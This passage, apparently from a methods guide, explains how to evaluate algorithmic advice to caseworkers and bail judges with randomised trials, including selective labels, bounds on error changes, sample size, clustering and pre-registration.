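The bias of case-level randomisation therefore applies to about a fifth of these trials, and the crossover trials also risk carry-over between periods. But even trials with separate groups may not measure long-term effects. In the trials that randomised decision-makers, the median number of decisions per person was 25, which a busy caseworker might make in a few days. Three-quarters of all the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, so most of the evidence describes people who have only just started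 using the algorithm.

The median trial had 89 decision-makers, too few for the double wedge to beat case-level randomisation in most of the simulations above. Such small samples help explain why researchers seldom try to separate the four effects, but they don't justify ignoring adaptation altogether. Researchers can plot any trial's results by how many recommendations each person has already seen.

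The count of 51 is approximate. The AI research tool Elicit searched for the papers and extracted the details, and one researcher checked them. In 36 cases, she changed Elicit's answer on whether a trial dealt with adaptation, including 22 changes from no to yes.

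## Judging accuracy when the right answer is often unobserved

In the benefits office, an audit has so far supplied the correct decision on every claim. A bail court has no such audit and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whether anyone observes the correct answer, or label.

The problem also arises outside the courts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of doctors who decide whether to extend a comatose patient's life support by predicting whether the patient will recover. If they withdraw it, they can't find out whether the patient would have recovered. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour recalls advising a small-loans company that had repayment records only for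 the loans its officers had approved.

### Why comparing released defendants is misleading

Suppose that a court shows a judge the algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases, and that defendants who stay in jail cannot offend. The table gives two possible results of this experiment, per 1,000 cases in each arm.

| | Released | Released and offended | Share of those released who offended |
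|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| With advice, if it makes the judge harsher | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| With advice, if it makes the judge more lenient | 750 | 155 | 20.7% |

The harsher judge releases 200 fewer people, of whom only 80 would have offended, but the last column makes the advice seem to greatly improve this judge's decisions. It also makes the more lenient judge look slightly worse, although 35 of the 50 extra people released do not offend.

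Randomisation does not remove this bias. It makes the 1,000 defendants in each arm alike on average, but the judge chooses whom to release after the court has shown or hidden the advice, so the people released in one arm can differ from those released in the other. Adjusting for age and criminal record would remove the bias only if the judge relied on nothing else, and bail judges often hear information that is not in any database.

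Counting offences among all 1,000 defendants is a fair comparison, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Offences fall from 140 to 60 under the harsher judge, but they would also fall if the judge detained an extra 200 people at random.

### How the trial reveals the change in errors

The judge can err by releasing someone who then offends (a missed offender) or by jailing someone who would not have offended (a wrongful detention). The court can count missed offenders but not wrongful detentions. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial still reveals how much advice changes the number of wrongful detentions.

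Suppose the judge releases 700 people without advice, of whom 140 offend, and 720 with advice, of whom 130 offend. The argument has three steps:

1. Some defendants would not offend if released. How many there are does not depend on what the judge sees, so randomisation makes their number equal in the two arms, on average.
2. In each arm, the judge releases some of these people and detains the rest. Correct releases and wrongful detentions therefore add up to the same total in both arms.
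3. Correct releases rise from 560 to 590. Wrongful detentions must therefore fall by 30.

As an equation,

change in wrongful detentions = −(change in correct releases).

The full table contains one unknown number, w, the wrongful detentions without advice.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, offended | 140 | 130 | −10 |
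| Detained, would not have offended | w | w − 30 | −30 |
| Detained, would have offended | 300 − w | 310 − w | +10 |

Advice prevents 40 errors per 1,000 cases: 10 missed offenders and 30 wrongful detentions. The trial can show that advice made the judge more accurate, but not how many errors remain. Since no entry in the table can be negative, w, the number of wrongful detentions per 1,000 cases without advice, could be anywhere from 30 to 300. The judge's error rate without advice could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 44%.

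The same limit applies to any rate whose denominator includes detained people. For example, when the judge decides without algorithmic advice, the share of would-be offenders released could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

D’Amour points out that the calculation needs only two figures that many organisations already track, the share of people they accept and the share of all cases that end badly. When both kinds of error count equally,

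change in errors = 2 × change in missed offenders − change in releases.

Here that is 2 × (−10) − 20 = −40. The harsher judge in the earlier table makes 40 more errors with advice, and the more lenient one makes 20 fewer. Comparing only released defendants had suggested the opposite for both judges.

The benefits office could use the same method to save on audits, because it would not have to investigate refused claims. It could check only the claims that caseworkers granted in both arms and count the correct grants. If correct grants rise by 2 percentage points, wrongful refusals have fallen by 2 points.

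### What the calculation assumes

The method assumes random assignment, no interference between cases and, most importantly, that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the last assumption would fail if a defendant behaved differently because the judge had told them about the recommendation.

"Release" may also mean something different in the two arms. In Dane County the judge could order monitoring, drug tests or a ban on contacting someone, and the analysis leaves these conditions out. Suppose seeing the printout leads a judge to add monitoring for people who would have been released anyway, and 10 of them who would have offended now do not. The calculation then gives 10 fewer missed offenders and 10 more correct releases, and therefore 10 fewer wrongful detentions. The calculated total falls by 20 errors, although the judge has released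 the same people. An office should therefore record every condition attached to a decision and check whether the advice changes them.

The outcome must also be recorded equally well in both arms. If probation officers see the risk score and watch high-scoring people more closely, they will discover more of those people's offences.

Researchers can use the method without knowing why the judge releases one person and detains another. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider this an important advantage because human decisions often depend on things researchers cannot observe.

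### Measuring over-reliance with missing answers

The office or court can repeat the calculation separately for each type of recommendation if it has logged the hidden recommendations. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention in 280 of the 1,000 cases and release in the other 720.

| | Released without advice | Of whom offended | Released with advice | Of whom offended | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
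| Detention recommended | 80 | 40 | 45 | 20 | −5 |
| Release recommended | 620 | 100 | 675 | 110 | −35 |

When the algorithm recommends detention, showing the judge the advice results in 20 fewer missed offenders but 15 more wrongful detentions. The judge correctly releases 40 people whom the algorithm recommends detaining when the advice is hidden, but only 25 of them when it is shown. The rate of over-reliance on wrong recommendations to detain is 15/40, or 37.5%, if seeing such a recommendation never leads the judge to release someone they would otherwise have detained.

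The court can count the harm from wrong recommendations to release, but it cannot calculate the equivalent rate of over-reliance. Advice leads the judge to release 10 more people who offend, but nobody knows how many of those the judge detains without advice would have offended if released.

### Accuracy in the Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the 1,891 Dane County cases, treating cash bail as detention and a signature bond as release. The correct decision is cash bail if the person would misbehave on a signature bond. They found no significant change in the judge's accuracy, whether misbehaving meant missing a court date, committing a new crime, or committing a new violent crime.

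Ben-Michael and colleagues present their estimates as graphs, but counts from a 2025 talk on their work allow a simple calculation without their statistical adjustments. The table gives the change in percentage points when the judge saw the assessment.

| Outcome | Misbehaved on a signature bond | Unnecessary cash bail | All errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 (−6.6 to 8.1) |
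| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 (−9.0 to 5.5) |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 (−3.0 to 7.0) |

The row for missed court dates needs particular caution because the rate is 29% of cases in the counts from the talk but 18% in the 2024 version of the paper.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but these intervals are wide given how little the printout influenced decisions. It raised agreement with the assessment by only 5.6 percentage points. If it changed no more than 5.6% of decisions, it could not have changed the error rate by more than 5.6 points in either direction, and the interval for new crime covers almost that whole range. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the assessment helped the judge, but it does not show that the assessment made no difference. The researchers describe the results as an illustration of their method, based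 on interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled.

They also searched for a rule about when to show the assessment, using new crime as the outcome. The best rule they found showed it to judges only in cases with the flag for violence and relatively high scores for both other risks. Compared with never showing the assessment, this rule would reduce the error rate by about 1 point.

### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

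A manager may also want to know whether the algorithm would do better without the judge. The trial has no arm in which the algorithm decides, but the algorithm's logged recommendations show what it would have decided in every case. However, the outcomes of those decisions may not have been observed.

When the judge and the algorithm disagree, the court can observe whether the person offends only if the judge released them. In the invented trial, among cases decided without advice, the judge released 80 people whom the algorithm would have detained. Forty of them offended, so the algorithm would have avoided 40 errors and made 40 others. The judge also detained 100 people whom the algorithm would have released. If none of them would have offended, the algorithm alone would make 100 fewer errors than the judge, and if all of them would have, it would make 100 more.

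The other arm narrows this range. There, the judge saw the advice and released 675 of the 720 people whom the algorithm would release, and 110 of them offended. The outcome is unknown for the other 45. Since randomisation makes the two groups of 720 alike, each contains between 110 and 155 would-be offenders. Without advice, the judge released 100 of these offenders, so between 10 and 55 must be among the 100 people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would release. The algorithm alone would therefore make between 80 fewer and 10 more errors than the unaided judge.

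Compared with the judge who sees the advice, the range is from 40 fewer errors to 50 more. More cases would make the ends of this range more precise, but only further assumptions or new kinds of data could bring them together. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains an exact answer to a similar problem by assuming that recorded information is enough to account for which outcomes are missing. That assumption is hard to defend when a judge has heard the defendant speak, because the judge may have acted on something that was not recorded.

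#### The Dane County assessment and a language model

The bounds were informative in Dane County because the assessment was usually harsher than the judge. In only 7.4% of cases in the arm with the printout, the assessment recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the bounds on the difference in error rates can be at most twice as wide as that share, or about 15 percentage points before allowing for chance. In the later Utah trial, the corresponding share was 46.1%, which allows a width of up to 92 points, so the method by itself might reveal almost nothing there about the algorithm alone.

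Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the assessment alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the Dane County judge imposed, for all three outcomes. The assessment's total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's only for violent crime. The paper's introduction also claims a higher rate for missed court dates, but its detailed results do not support this.

The violent-crime result arises partly because one recommendation is judged by three separate outcomes. The assessment recommends cash bail in just over a third of cases, for any of several risks, but only about one defendant in twenty is arrested for a violent crime. Most of those recommendations will therefore look unnecessary if preventing violence is the only aim. For example, recommending cash bail for a defendant who would miss a court date but not be arrested for a violent crime would count as an error.

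The same data can test an algorithm that was not part of the trial, because the test needs only the algorithm's decision on each past case. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts that the assessment uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 too would have imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This result covers only one older model and one prompt, and a newer model might do better.

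### When one error costs more than the other

The calculations so far treat a missed offender and a wrongful detention as equally bad. Let c be the cost of a wrongful detention, counting a missed offender as 1. Then

change in total cost = change in missed offenders + c × change in wrongful detentions.

| Invented result | Missed offenders | Wrongful detentions | Advice reduces the total cost if |
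|---|---|---|---|
| 720 released with advice | −10 | −30 | c has any value |
| Harsher judge, 500 released | −80 | +120 | c is below 0.67 |
| More lenient judge, 750 released | +15 | −35 | c is above 0.43 |

In the first result, both errors fall, so everyone should prefer the advice. In the other two, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the advice helped. Reporting the break-even value shows them what they disagree about.

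D'Amour notes that the two kinds of error may harm different people. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, while an applicant suffers when the lender wrongly refuses a loan. Since the lender sees the defaults but not the wrongful refusals, it may give the refusals too little weight.

Correct detentions can also do harm, since the person may lose a job or a home. An appendix to Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper shows that one can still estimate the change in total harm from the trial. With the harsher judge and c = 0.5, advice reduces total harm by 20 units per 1,000 cases if correct detentions do none. If each one does 0.3 units of harm, the 80 additional correct detentions add 24 units, so advice raises total harm by 4 units.

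In Dane County, the evidence favoured the unaided judge over the assessment alone when c was at least 1.63 for missed court dates or 0.35 for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a threshold of 1.78 for new crime in the published version of their paper. Below these thresholds, the comparison was inconclusive. They found no value of c between 0.01 and 100 at which the evidence favoured the assessment. The thresholds mark where the difference becomes statistically significant, not where the two options break even, so a larger trial could move them.

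### Whether bail would have prevented the offence

This definition of accuracy counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released on a signature bond, even if bail would not stop them. This matters in Dane County because some defendants there pay the bail and are released.

In their earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues considered what each person would do under both decisions. They divided defendants into three groups, which statisticians call principal strata:

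- preventable cases, who would offend only on a signature bond;
- risky cases, who would offend under either decision;
- safe cases, who would offend under neither.

They then estimated how the printout changed the judge's decisions within each group. Ideally, it would lead to more cash bail in preventable cases and less in safe ones. These estimates are closer to what a court wants to know, because bail does some good only in preventable cases.

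Each defendant receives only one decision, so nobody can observe which group they belong to, and the method needs stronger assumptions. The three groups leave out anyone who would offend only if the judge required cash bail, for example because a stay in jail cost them their job, so the method assumes there are no such people. Estimating effects within the groups requires a further assumption, for example that the recorded facts account for any link between the judge's decision and how a defendant would behave. The later method avoids both assumptions but cannot separate preventable cases from risky ones.

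### Other sources of correct answers

An organisation can sometimes obtain the missing answers instead of working around them.

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | What happened after the decision | The decision may have changed or hidden the outcome |
| Audit of a random sample | A fresh investigation, whatever the first decision | Expensive, and impossible for events that never happened |
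| Expert panel | An agreed judgement on each file | Experts may share the same mistakes |
| Archived cases | Outcomes that are already known | Past decisions determined which outcomes exist |
| Constructed cases | An answer built into the case | The cases may be simpler than real ones |

Follow-up works best when the outcome can be observed whatever the decision. The child protection trial used hospital admissions for injuries, which appear in medical records whether or not social workers investigate the family. But an investigation can prevent an injury, so the absence of an injury does not prove that investigating was unnecessary. Such a trial can show that advice made children safer, but not which decisions were right.

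A random audit of refused claims would let the benefits office estimate its actual error rate. Appeals are a poor substitute, because claimants who appeal differ from those who give up. Some courts or lenders could collect similar data by granting release or loans in a few borderline cases chosen at random, but this exposes other people to risk.

An expert panel should not know the arm, the recommendation or the original decision. If panel members see the recommendation, they may repeat its mistakes and make the advice look better than it is. Panel mistakes that are unrelated to the arm or the decisions only shrink the measured effect. If the panel is wrong on 5% of claims, a fall in the true error rate from 20% to 15.6% will be measured as a fall from 23% to 19%, or 4.0 points instead of 4.4.

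Agreement among experts can also fill gaps in the records. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) trained an algorithm on observed outcomes combined with inferred expert agreement. In simulations with selective labels, this method outperformed the alternatives in every setting except the one identified as its failure mode. However, using expert agreement to judge advice is somewhat circular. If every experienced caseworker wrongly refuses people with irregular pay, correct advice to grant their claims will appear to mislead staff.

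Selective labels remain a problem when experiments use archived cases. The loan specialists who tested coarsened scores judged past applications with known repayment records, which exist only where a lender granted the loan. The results may not apply to the weaker applicants whom lenders turned away.

Differences between past decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on judges who varied in leniency and received cases more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would detain, so researchers can observe how they behave. From the people the lenient judge released, an algorithm can choose whom to detain until it has released as few people as the strict judge. Researchers can then compare the offences committed by the people each released. The researchers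 found that algorithms could do better than some judges. However, no judge releases everyone, so outcomes for the riskiest defendants remain unobserved.

Constructed cases avoid the problem of unobserved right answers. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used legal cases in which the witnesses' testimony pointed to one verdict. Participants who judged a case before seeing wrong AI advice came closer to that verdict than those who saw the advice first. Such experiments are well suited to studying over-reliance, but they can't show how often advice would mislead judges in real cases with conflicting evidence.

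### When there is no correct answer

Some decisions, such as whom a university should admit, have no correct answer even in principle. A trial can still estimate how much the advice changes these decisions, as the trial that swapped admissions scores did, and whether the change is larger for some groups of applicants.

The office can also measure consistency by giving each closed file to two people in the same arm and counting how often they decide differently. If pairs disagree on 30% of files without the advice and 20% with it, an applicant's chances depend less on who reads the file. This is a benefit only if the advice is reasonable, since a biased algorithm can make decisions more consistent but less fair.

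Another approach uses only what actually happened. It assigns a numerical loss to each decision and each later event, then compares the totals. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a consequentialist perspective and contrasts it with asking what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. In the counts from the Dane County talk, the use of cash bail hardly changed when the judge saw the assessment, and the share of all defendants with a new crime was 0.7 percentage points lower (95% interval −4.7 to 3.4), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

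Adding up costs in this way cannot show whether a particular person needed to be in jail. Many arguments about cash bail are about that question, according to the same paper. Someone who objects that bail punishes the poor is asking what would have happened if the judge had released a defendant who could not pay.

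## Sample size, standard errors and the analysis plan

Once an office has decided how to judge decisions, it has to work out how many cases and people to include. A test big enough to measure the overall error rate can easily be too small to measure over-reliance, because over-reliance can only be measured in cases where the advice is wrong.

### Counting the informative cases

Suppose the benefits office randomises claims and wants to detect a rise in errors from 20% to 30% on claims the algorithm gets wrong. It chooses 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. It tests at the 5% level, meaning it accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) give the standard formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. The number of decisions needed in each arm is

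m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P1(1 − P1) + P2(1 − P2)] / (P1 − P2)²,

where P1 and P2 are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here m is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

The algorithm is wrong on 800 of the office's 8,000 claims. With 400 of these in each arm, the pilot has about 91% power, so it is large enough.

By the same formula, detecting the overall fall in errors from 20% to 15.6% takes about 1,180 claims per arm. The change in errors on claims that the algorithm gets wrong is more than twice as large, but collecting 290 such claims takes 2,900 claims per arm. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time, collecting them would take 29,000 claims per arm.

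Experiments that ask for a first answer have the same shortage. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used sequences of 30 problems with an AI that was right on 71% or 64% of them, which leaves about 9 or 11 wrong recommendations per sequence. Even fewer count towards over-reliance, because some wrong recommendations match the participant's first answer.

Courts and lenders that can't observe every right answer need larger samples still. To calculate the change in errors from released defendants alone, a court counts +1 for each one who offends, −1 for each one who does not and 0 for everyone detained. These values vary more than a simple count of errors, so in the invented bail trial the court would need two to four times as many cases as it would if it knew every right answer.

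### Randomising caseworkers

If the office randomises caseworkers instead, to avoid bias from learning across claims, it needs more claims because caseworkers differ in skill. The intra-class correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between caseworkers. Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample size by

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC,

where n is the number of relevant decisions per caseworker. Each caseworker has about 20 claims that the algorithm gets wrong. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the office needs about 570 such claims per arm. It has 400, and its power falls to about 65%.

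| ICC | Design effect | Claims needed per arm | Caseworkers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 345 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 566 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 841 | 43 |

Adding caseworkers helps much more than adding claims. With an ICC of 0.05, the office could recruit nine more caseworkers per arm, or keep its 20 per arm and run the pilot two and a half times as long. With an ICC of 0.10, no number of extra claims would be enough, because 20 caseworkers cannot provide more information than 20 / 0.10 = 200 independent claims.

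The ICC is often uncertain, so it is sensible to try several values. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 for their experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The office could estimate its own ICC from past audits. It should also allow for unequal workloads, since Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average number of claims per person underestimates the required sample size.

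Randomising caseworkers increases the sample needed to measure the overall error rate even more. Each caseworker decides 200 claims, so with the same ICC the design effect is 10.95, and detecting the 4.4-point improvement would take 65 caseworkers per arm. Over-reliance is therefore harder to measure than the average effect when the office randomises claims, but it may be easier when the office randomises caseworkers, if the effect on over-reliance is much larger.

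### Adjusting for what came before the advice

The office can recover much of this lost precision by adjusting for each caseworker's pre-pilot error rate. Rutterford and colleagues say the earlier value of the outcome is arguably the strongest factor for reducing the ICC. If adjustment cuts the ICC from 0.05 to 0.01, the office would need about 345 claims per arm to measure over-reliance and about 3,500 to measure the overall effect. It has 400 and 4,000, so the pilot would be large enough for both. Past errors may predict over-reliance less well, though, because a caseworker who is accurate without advice may still defer to bad advice.

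When the office randomises claims, differences in skill largely cancel out, but adjusting for the type of claim or the algorithm's logged score can still help. In either design, the office should choose the adjustments before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could try several and report the most flattering result.

#### Adjusting for what the advice changed

The adjustment must use only information from before the software shows or hides the recommendation. Opening the recommendation, following it and spending a long time on the claim all happen afterwards, so comparing claims by any of these can mislead, as it did with the chat assistant. The table shows what happens if the office divides claims by whether the decision matched the recommendation.

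| | Error rate when the decision matched | Error rate when it did not | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 2.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| Recommendation shown | 3.7% | 64.3% | 15.6% |

A decision that matches an accurate algorithm is usually right, so nearly the same gap in error rates appears whether or not anyone sees the advice. The difference between 64% and 4% in the second row therefore doesn't measure how much following the advice reduces errors. Among decisions that matched the advice, the error rate was 2.7% when the advice was hidden and 3.7% when it was shown. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the advice either, because showing it brought in extra claims on which the caseworker would otherwise have disagreed, so the two groups contain different claims.

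The sepsis experiment includes a comparison of this kind. Physicians chose from a grid of treatments, and some saw a single treatment recommended by an AI. When that recommendation was poor, those who chose a treatment one step away from it had 48 times the odds of choosing the best treatment, compared with those who moved further away. Sivaraman and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans. They may be right, but the best treatments may simply have been next to the recommended ones. Physicians without advice also chose adjacent treatments in 25.5% of such decisions. With advice, the share was 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

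The algorithm produces its recommendation before the software determines whether to show it, so analysts can safely divide claims by whether the algorithm was right, provided that the audit does not depend on the arm.

### People and cases are both samples

Planting wrong recommendations on closed claims produces informative decisions quickly, but many of those decisions concern the same claims. If one planted error is very convincing, it misleads many caseworkers.

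Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) show in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that ignoring variation among cases can seriously bias an analysis. The cases in an experiment, like the people, are a sample of those the experimenter might have used. An analysis that allows only for variation among people can report an effect that disappears with new cases. They propose a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much results vary across people and across cases at the same time.

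In a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), the same researchers give a formula for the design in which each person sees each case in only one of two arms. It amounts to

(standard error)² = variance of the effect across people / number of people + variance of the effect across cases / number of cases + 4 × remaining variance / number of decisions.

Suppose 40 caseworkers each decide the same 40 closed claims, half with a wrong recommendation and half with none, and wrong advice lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. The effect varies across caseworkers with a standard deviation of 10 points. It also varies across claims, with a standard deviation of 20 points, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. The remaining variance is 0.18.

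| Design | Decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 caseworkers, same 40 claims | 1,600 | 4.1 points |
| 160 caseworkers, same 40 claims | 6,400 | 3.4 points |
| 40 caseworkers, same 160 claims | 6,400 | 2.5 points |
| Four groups of 10 caseworkers, each group with its own 40 claims | 1,600 | 3.1 points |

Treating the 1,600 decisions in the first design as independent would give a standard error of only 2.2 points. The 95% interval would then run from about 14 to 22 points, when it should run from about 10 to 26. With the same 40 claims, adding caseworkers could not reduce the standard error below 3.2 points, no matter how many were added. The last design is the most efficient, because it reduces the standard error without giving anyone extra work.

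Judd and colleagues cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. Some experiments on medical advice have even fewer stimuli. The trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan planted errors in only three cases, so recruiting hundreds more physicians would have shown little about how convincing other errors would be.

#### The radiologists' version

Radiology's version of this analysis is called multi-reader multi-case analysis. A sample of radiologists reads a sample of scans using each of two methods, such as reading with and without AI. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends such studies for validating new technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*.

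In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) show how the sample size depends on whom the result should apply to. Their example compares two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging for finding a tear in the aorta. The measure of accuracy is the chance that a radiologist rates a patient with the condition as more suspicious than one without it. To have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 with five radiologists, a study would need these numbers of patients:

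| The result should apply to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Similar radiologists and similar patients | 213 |
| These five radiologists and similar patients | 126 |
| Similar radiologists and these patients | 166 |

To generalise to similar radiologists and patients, a study with eight radiologists would need 134 patients to reach 80% power, while one with three radiologists would fall short even with 2,000 patients. The eight radiologists would each use both methods, producing 2,144 readings. If each radiologist used only one method, the study would need 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings.

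### What one decision-maker can show

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a result that is meant to apply to other readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 17 radiologists in Singapore, but only four were consultants, so its results for consultants alone come from the minimum recommended number of readers.

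Because the Dane County trial had only one judge, its standard error of 2.0 points for the gain in agreement measures how the result might vary with other defendants, but not with other judges. The result can apply to similar future cases before this judge, as long as the judge's habits stay the same. A separate trial in Utah found a similar gain in agreement, which is some evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one person.

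If the benefits office wants a result only for its current 40 caseworkers, and each of them works in both arms, it can treat them as fixed and needs fewer claims. It should then not present the result as evidence about caseworkers in other offices.

### Randomisation tests

The formulas above rely on approximations that can fail when there are few people or sites. A randomisation test avoids them by using the random assignment itself. It starts from the assumption that the advice changed no decision at all. If so, every caseworker would have made the same errors in either arm, and the observed gap is only an accident of who landed where. The analyst then

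1. calculates the gap in error rates between the real arms;
2. reassigns caseworkers to arms at random, by the same procedure as in the trial, leaving their decisions unchanged;
3. calculates the new gap, and repeats this thousands of times;
4. counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

If 3% of the reassignments produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.03. The analyst must shuffle the same units the office randomised. Shuffling individual claims when the office randomised caseworkers would make the result look far too certain.

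The test also shows when a trial is too small to produce a low p-value. With six offices, three in each arm, there are 20 possible assignments. The most extreme result and its mirror image account for two of them, so the p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the effect. Eight offices, four in each arm, allow 70 assignments and a smallest p-value of about 0.03.

Choosing this test need not reduce power much. Rutterford and colleagues cite a comparison by Austin and colleagues in which it had about the same power as five other methods for clustered yes-or-no outcomes. A small p-value shows only that the advice probably changed some decisions, so the office still needs an estimate and an interval to learn by how much.

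### What to fix beforehand

An office with a large dataset can compare dozens of groups and outcomes, and some differences will look impressive by chance. Pre-registration limits this problem by having the office write down its analysis plan and deposit a dated copy before anyone sees the results.

| Decision | Example for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Change in the error rate when recommendations are shown instead of hidden, on claims the algorithm gets wrong |
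| Smallest effect that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Main analysis | All claims by assigned arm, adjusted for caseworkers' past error rates |
| Subgroups | New and experienced caseworkers only |
| Several arms | Holm correction |
| Exclusions and end date | Duplicate claims only; stop after 8,000 claims |
| Reading of a null result | "No important harm" only if the 95% interval excludes a rise of 5 points or more |

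The office should base the smallest effect it wants to detect on the consequences of errors. A 5-point rise in the error rate on 800 claims means 40 more people get a wrong decision, and the office has to judge whether the benefits elsewhere justify that. It should not simply copy the effect from an earlier pilot, because the new test could then miss smaller effects that still matter. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% requires about 1,090 claims in each arm for which the algorithm's advice is wrong. With only 400 such claims per arm, the office would miss that rise about six times in ten, even if it randomised claims.

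Comparing subgroups takes a larger sample than most people expect. Suppose half of the claims go to new caseworkers and half to experienced ones. To detect a 10-point difference in the advice's effect between the two groups, the office needs about four times as many claims as to detect a 10-point effect overall. The office should therefore name one or two subgroups in advance and treat findings about any others as ideas for a later test.

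#### Correcting for several arms

Each extra arm adds another chance of a false positive. The Holm method limits this risk by testing the p-values from smallest to largest and stopping at the first failure. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025. To keep 80% power at the strictest threshold, the office would need about 387 claims per arm instead of 290.

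Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result non-significant, as happened in the sepsis experiment. In that experiment, 228 physicians each received one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random, and had one case without advice. Their odds of making the best choice were 1.69 times as high when they saw a single recommended treatment as when they had no advice. The 95% interval, from 1.10 to 2.58, excludes 1, so the result would normally count as significant. But after correction for the six possible comparisons among the four conditions, the p-value was 0.077.

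Sivaraman and colleagues also changed their main outcome. Their registered plan used an expert panel's seven-point ratings of each treatment, but the published analysis uses how often physicians chose a treatment with the top rating, a measure that is easier to interpret. They disclosed the change, which readers can check against the registered plan, and also reported the original analysis, which gave consistent results.

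### Finding no effect and ruling one out

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the advice made no difference or that the test was too small. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports no significant change in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when participants saw an AI-written analysis of the case, and suggests that the analysis may not help people to reflect critically. The lack of significance alone can't establish that the analysis doesn't help. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the Dane County judge's error rate as "unchanged" by the printout, although the trial's wide intervals include sizeable changes in either direction.

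To rule out an important effect, the office needs to set an equivalence margin, which is the largest change it would treat as negligible. The table is for a trial in which the office randomises claims, and it uses a margin of 5 points for errors on claims the algorithm gets wrong.

| Such claims per arm | Estimated change | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +10 points | 4.0 to 16.0 | Errors rise, perhaps by less than the margin |
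| 400 | +1 point | −4.6 to 6.6 | No effect found, but an important rise remains possible |
| 1,600 | +1 point | −1.8 to 3.8 | No effect found, and an important one ruled out |
| 4,000 | +3 points | 1.2 to 4.8 | Errors rise, but by less than the margin |

The second and third results have the same estimate, and neither is statistically significant, but only the third supports a claim that the advice does no important harm. The admissions trial was like the second result, because its confidence interval included the possibility that the choice of model raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

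Even if the office's pilot had found no difference, it could not have ruled out a 5-point rise, because its interval would have run from about −5.5 to 5.5. If the true effect is zero, the office needs about 1,000 claims per arm that the algorithm gets wrong for an 80% chance of ruling out such a rise. This is a non-inferiority test, which is used to rule out only a harmful change. An equivalence test must also rule out an important fall. That takes about 1,350 such claims per arm if the whole 95% interval has to lie within the margin, or about 1,100 with the 90% interval that many analysts use.

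The plan must state the margin before the results arrive, because an office that chose it afterwards could always make it wide enough to fit them. Calculating the test's power afterwards is no substitute for setting the margin in advance. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the confidence interval, and quote the statisticians Hoenig and Heisey as saying that power calculations add nothing once the interval is known.

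## Running the test on live decisions

Once the office has settled its analysis plan, it runs the test on real claims, where a software fault or a bad recommendation can cost a claimant money. It can catch most problems early by working through four stages, each riskier for claimants than the one before.

| Stage | What caseworkers see | What the office learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nothing new | How accurate the algorithm is on current claims, and whether the logs work |
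| Archived claims | Recommendations on closed claims | Whether staff understand the display, and how far wrong advice misleads them |
| Small live share | Recommendations on 400 real claims | Whether the system works in daily use |
| Full trial | Recommendations on half of the claims | How the advice changes decisions and errors |

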